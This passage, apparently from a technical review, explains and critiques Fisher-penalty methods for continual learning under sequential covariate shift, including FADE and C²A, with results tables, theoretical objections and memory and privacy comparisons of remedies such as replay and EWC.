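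Suppose each batch has 60% as many examples as there are weights, and the noise has the same variance as the true signal. With the true weights scaled to length 1, a model with all weights at zero has an error of 1. Without a penalty, the trained model's error settles at 2.5, which is worse. With a penalty near the best strength, the paper's formula gives an error of about 0.03 after 100 batches and 0.004 after 1,000.

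The best penalty strength for a planned sequence of T batches grows as T/ln T. Karpel and colleagues suggest tuning it on a short sequence and scaling it in proportion to the sequence length. If there is no noise and every batch follows the same rule, the best strength tends to zero, which agrees with the newer results on unregularised training.

The theory assumes that the features in every batch have the same mean and variance and are uncorrelated with one another. In the digit experiments, every batch had the same 500 images, with different label noise. The results show that penalties can average out noise, but they don't show that penalties can repair damage from input drift.

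None of these guarantees covers inputs that drift steadily in one direction, but a plain penalty can still help. In the example where the inputs turn by 1° per batch, a penalty of λ = 28 lowers the final error on the first input from 0.97 to 0.29, because smaller corrections leave the error in the weights less time to turn with the inputs. However, the final error on the newest input rises from 0 to 0.10.

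### How FADE works

FADE is the Fisher-based method that Khan and colleagues designed for sequential covariate shift. For each batch, it does the following:

1. **Measure sensitivity.** It computes the diagonal Fisher matrix I_t of the current model on the new batch.
2. **Compute a shift signal.** It multiplies the change in the Fisher matrix by the KL divergence between the new and previous inputs: τ_t = ‖I_t − I_(t−1)‖ × D_KL(P_t ‖ P_(t−1)).
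3. **Update if the signal is large.** If τ_t exceeds a threshold γ, it updates a running average of the Fisher matrices, I_global ← αI_global + (1 − α)I_t. It then minimises the loss on the new batch plus the penalty λ(θ − θ_(t−1))ᵀI_global(θ − θ_(t−1)).
4. **Otherwise, change nothing.** If τ_t is below the threshold, the model keeps its parameters and doesn't train on the batch.

The penalty is close to EWC's. The method differs in its running average, which gradually discards old importance estimates, and in its rule for when to train. If α is 0.9, the first batch's Fisher matrix has less than 1% of its original weight after 50 more updates.

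Khan and colleagues compared FADE with plain training, EWC, TENT and DIW. TENT adapts the normalisation layers to unlabelled inputs by making the model's predictions more confident, and DIW applies importance weighting to deep networks. The fraud row gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a random fraudulent transaction above a random honest one.

| Test | Plain training | EWC | TENT | DIW | FADE |
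|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild shift | 88.6% | 90.2% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 94.1% |
| Moderate shift | 76.1% | 79.4% | 80.7% | 80.2% | 88.5% |
| Severe shift | 65.3% | 69.0% | 70.2% | 69.7% | 81.6% |
| Digits on coloured backgrounds | 81.4% | 85.1% | 87.3% | 86.7% | 95.6% |
| Amazon reviews by category | 79.2% | 81.4% | 82.5% | 81.9% | 91.2% |
| Credit-card fraud (AUC) | 78.6% | 80.2% | 81.1% | 79.8% | 93.9% |
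| Forgetting (lower is better) | 5.2% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 3.4% | 1.4% |

In federated tests, FADE reached 64.8% on the FEMNIST handwriting data, compared with 58.2% for FedAvg and 62.5% for SCAFFOLD. Across the seven federated datasets, it beat SCAFFOLD by 0.8 to 2.3 points, less than the 3–5% given in the paper's conclusion.

### Does the evidence for FADE hold up?

If accurate, these are large gains for a method that adds only about 7% to memory use. But there are several reasons for doubt.

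**The streams mix several kinds of shift.** The CIFAR batches contain different classes, and some of the tabular datasets have altered class proportions, so P(y) changes along with the inputs. The digit and review streams are closer to pure covariate shift.

**The main accuracy is measured on the current batch, so it is weak evidence of retention.** FADE's loss also uses that batch's labels, although according to the abstract, the method needs no target labels. The datasets behind the separate forgetting figures are not named. The 5.2% forgetting for plain training is surprisingly low compared with the digit experiment by van de Ven and colleagues, where training in sequence lowered accuracy by almost 40 points.

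Skipping a batch leaves the model unchanged, so it can't cause forgetting. Khan and colleagues don't report how often FADE skipped a batch, so its low forgetting may come partly from skipping.

**The signal can miss important shifts.** Suppose a model y = ax has to approximate y = x², and the inputs change from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1 to one with mean −1 and the same variance. The KL divergence is 2, but the average of x² is the same for both, so the Fisher information doesn't change and τ is zero. FADE would keep a = 2, although the best value is now −2. The signal can also miss slow drift, because it compares only neighbouring batches.

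**Important details are missing or inconsistent.** The paper defines the Fisher matrix using the probability of the inputs, which an ordinary classifier doesn't provide, and gives no way to estimate the KL divergence between batches of images. The algorithm also has nothing to compare the first batch with. The penalty in the loss formula uses the running average from before the new batch, but the algorithm updates the average before applying the penalty. The new batch's Fisher information then restrains the parameters that most need to change to fit that batch.

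**The paper's text and tables disagree in two places.** In the text, FADE beats DIW by 19.3% on credit-card fraud, but the table shows a difference of 14.1 points, or 17.7% in relative terms. The text also describes an ablation that removes the Fisher penalty, while the table describes one that removes the Fisher term only from the shift signal, so the ablation study doesn't show how much the penalty contributes.

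**The comparison leaves out replay.** It therefore doesn't show how much accuracy a small buffer of stored examples would have given, which matters because avoiding such storage is one of FADE's selling points.

The theoretical claims are weaker still. Khan and colleagues state two theorems for losses that change at a limited rate. One bounds the total regret R after T batches:

R(T) ≤ √T(1 + log T) + (1/λ)Σ D_KL(P_t ‖ P_(t+1))

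Under persistent drift, the sum grows in proportion to T, so the bound doesn't guarantee that average regret falls. With λ = 0.1 and a divergence of 0.5 per step, the bound allows a regret of 5 per batch, so it is useless if the loss can't exceed 1.

The other theorem is that the parameters approach the best ones for the global distribution at a rate of 1/√T. This can't be true of the algorithm as written. If every batch comes from the same distribution, the true KL divergence is zero, so τ is zero and the model never trains. Unless its parameters start out optimal, they never approach the optimum, and its regret grows in proportion to T, which also contradicts the regret bound.

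The paper proves neither theorem, and no independent replication of FADE is known as of December 2026. The closest follow-up is the FIRE method of Khan and Syed, who both also worked on FADE.

### The evidence from C²A

Khan and Syed also introduced FADE's predecessor, C²A, in the February 2025 paper that gave the stricter definition of sequential shift. C²A applies an EWC-style penalty between each pair of consecutive batches, without a running average or a rule for skipping batches. They tested it mainly on image datasets split into 2 to 20 batches. On Fashion-MNIST in 20 batches, average accuracy was 72.9% with standard training and 81.5% with C²A.

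This may not be a correction for shift. As with FIRE, smaller batches also mean less training data. C²A starts each batch from the previous batch's weights, so it benefits from earlier data even without the penalty. The experiments don't test carrying over the weights without the penalty.

Other results are hard to interpret. For CIFAR-10 in five batches, the table lists accuracies of 36.8–38.5% for standard training but gives their average as 63.5%. C²A's average is 55.5%, so it is either 18 points better or 8 points worse, depending on which figures are right. C²A also scored 87.7% on the whole CIFAR-10 dataset, compared with 71.5% for standard training. With one batch, C²A has no previous batch to build a penalty from, so its loss is the same as in standard training. The penalty therefore can't explain the 16-point gain, unless C²A treated the cross-validation folds as batches.

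### What the remedies cost

Penalties can need more memory than replay. An 18-layer image network has about 11 million parameters. EWC stores an old value and a Fisher value for each parameter, which takes 88 megabytes in total at four bytes per number. The same space holds about 28,600 uncompressed CIFAR images, more than half of the CIFAR-10 training set. A full Fisher matrix for the network would take almost 500 terabytes.

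| Remedy | What the learner stores | Privacy | Effect on adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Old examples | Keeps raw data | Fewer new examples in each mini-batch |
| EWC | Old parameters and one importance value for each | No raw examples, but some information about them | Resists changes to important parameters |
| Full Fisher penalty | Old parameters and a value for every pair | As for EWC, with more detail | Resists only changes that affect old predictions, if the model is linear |
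| Plain ℓ2 penalty | Previous parameters | No extra data summary | Resists all changes equally |
| Limited steps | Nothing extra | No extra data summary | Learns less from each batch |
| FADE | Two batches, previous parameters and Fisher averages | Keeps raw data for a short time | Ignores batches with a weak shift signal |

Kirkpatrick and colleagues objected that the memory needed for replay grows with the number of tasks (here, batches). This is true if the learner keeps a fixed number of examples from each. If it fixes the total instead, memory stays constant, but the learner keeps fewer examples from each batch as batches accumulate. EWC's memory can also stay constant, because the learner can add the penalties for all past batches into one.

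Deleting the raw data doesn't guarantee privacy. In linear regression, the full Fisher matrix for a single example is xxᵀ, which reveals the whole input apart from its sign. With many examples, the matrix reveals much less about each one. If someone withdraws consent, the learner can delete their examples from a replay buffer but can't subtract their contribution from a Fisher matrix without the original data. Either way, the model may still retain what it learned from those examples.

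All these remedies make it harder for the learner to adapt if the labelling rule changes. With replay, a person can relabel or remove outdated examples in the buffer, but a Fisher matrix doesn't record which examples made a parameter important. The learner can only weaken the penalty, which also removes some protection for knowledge that is still correct.
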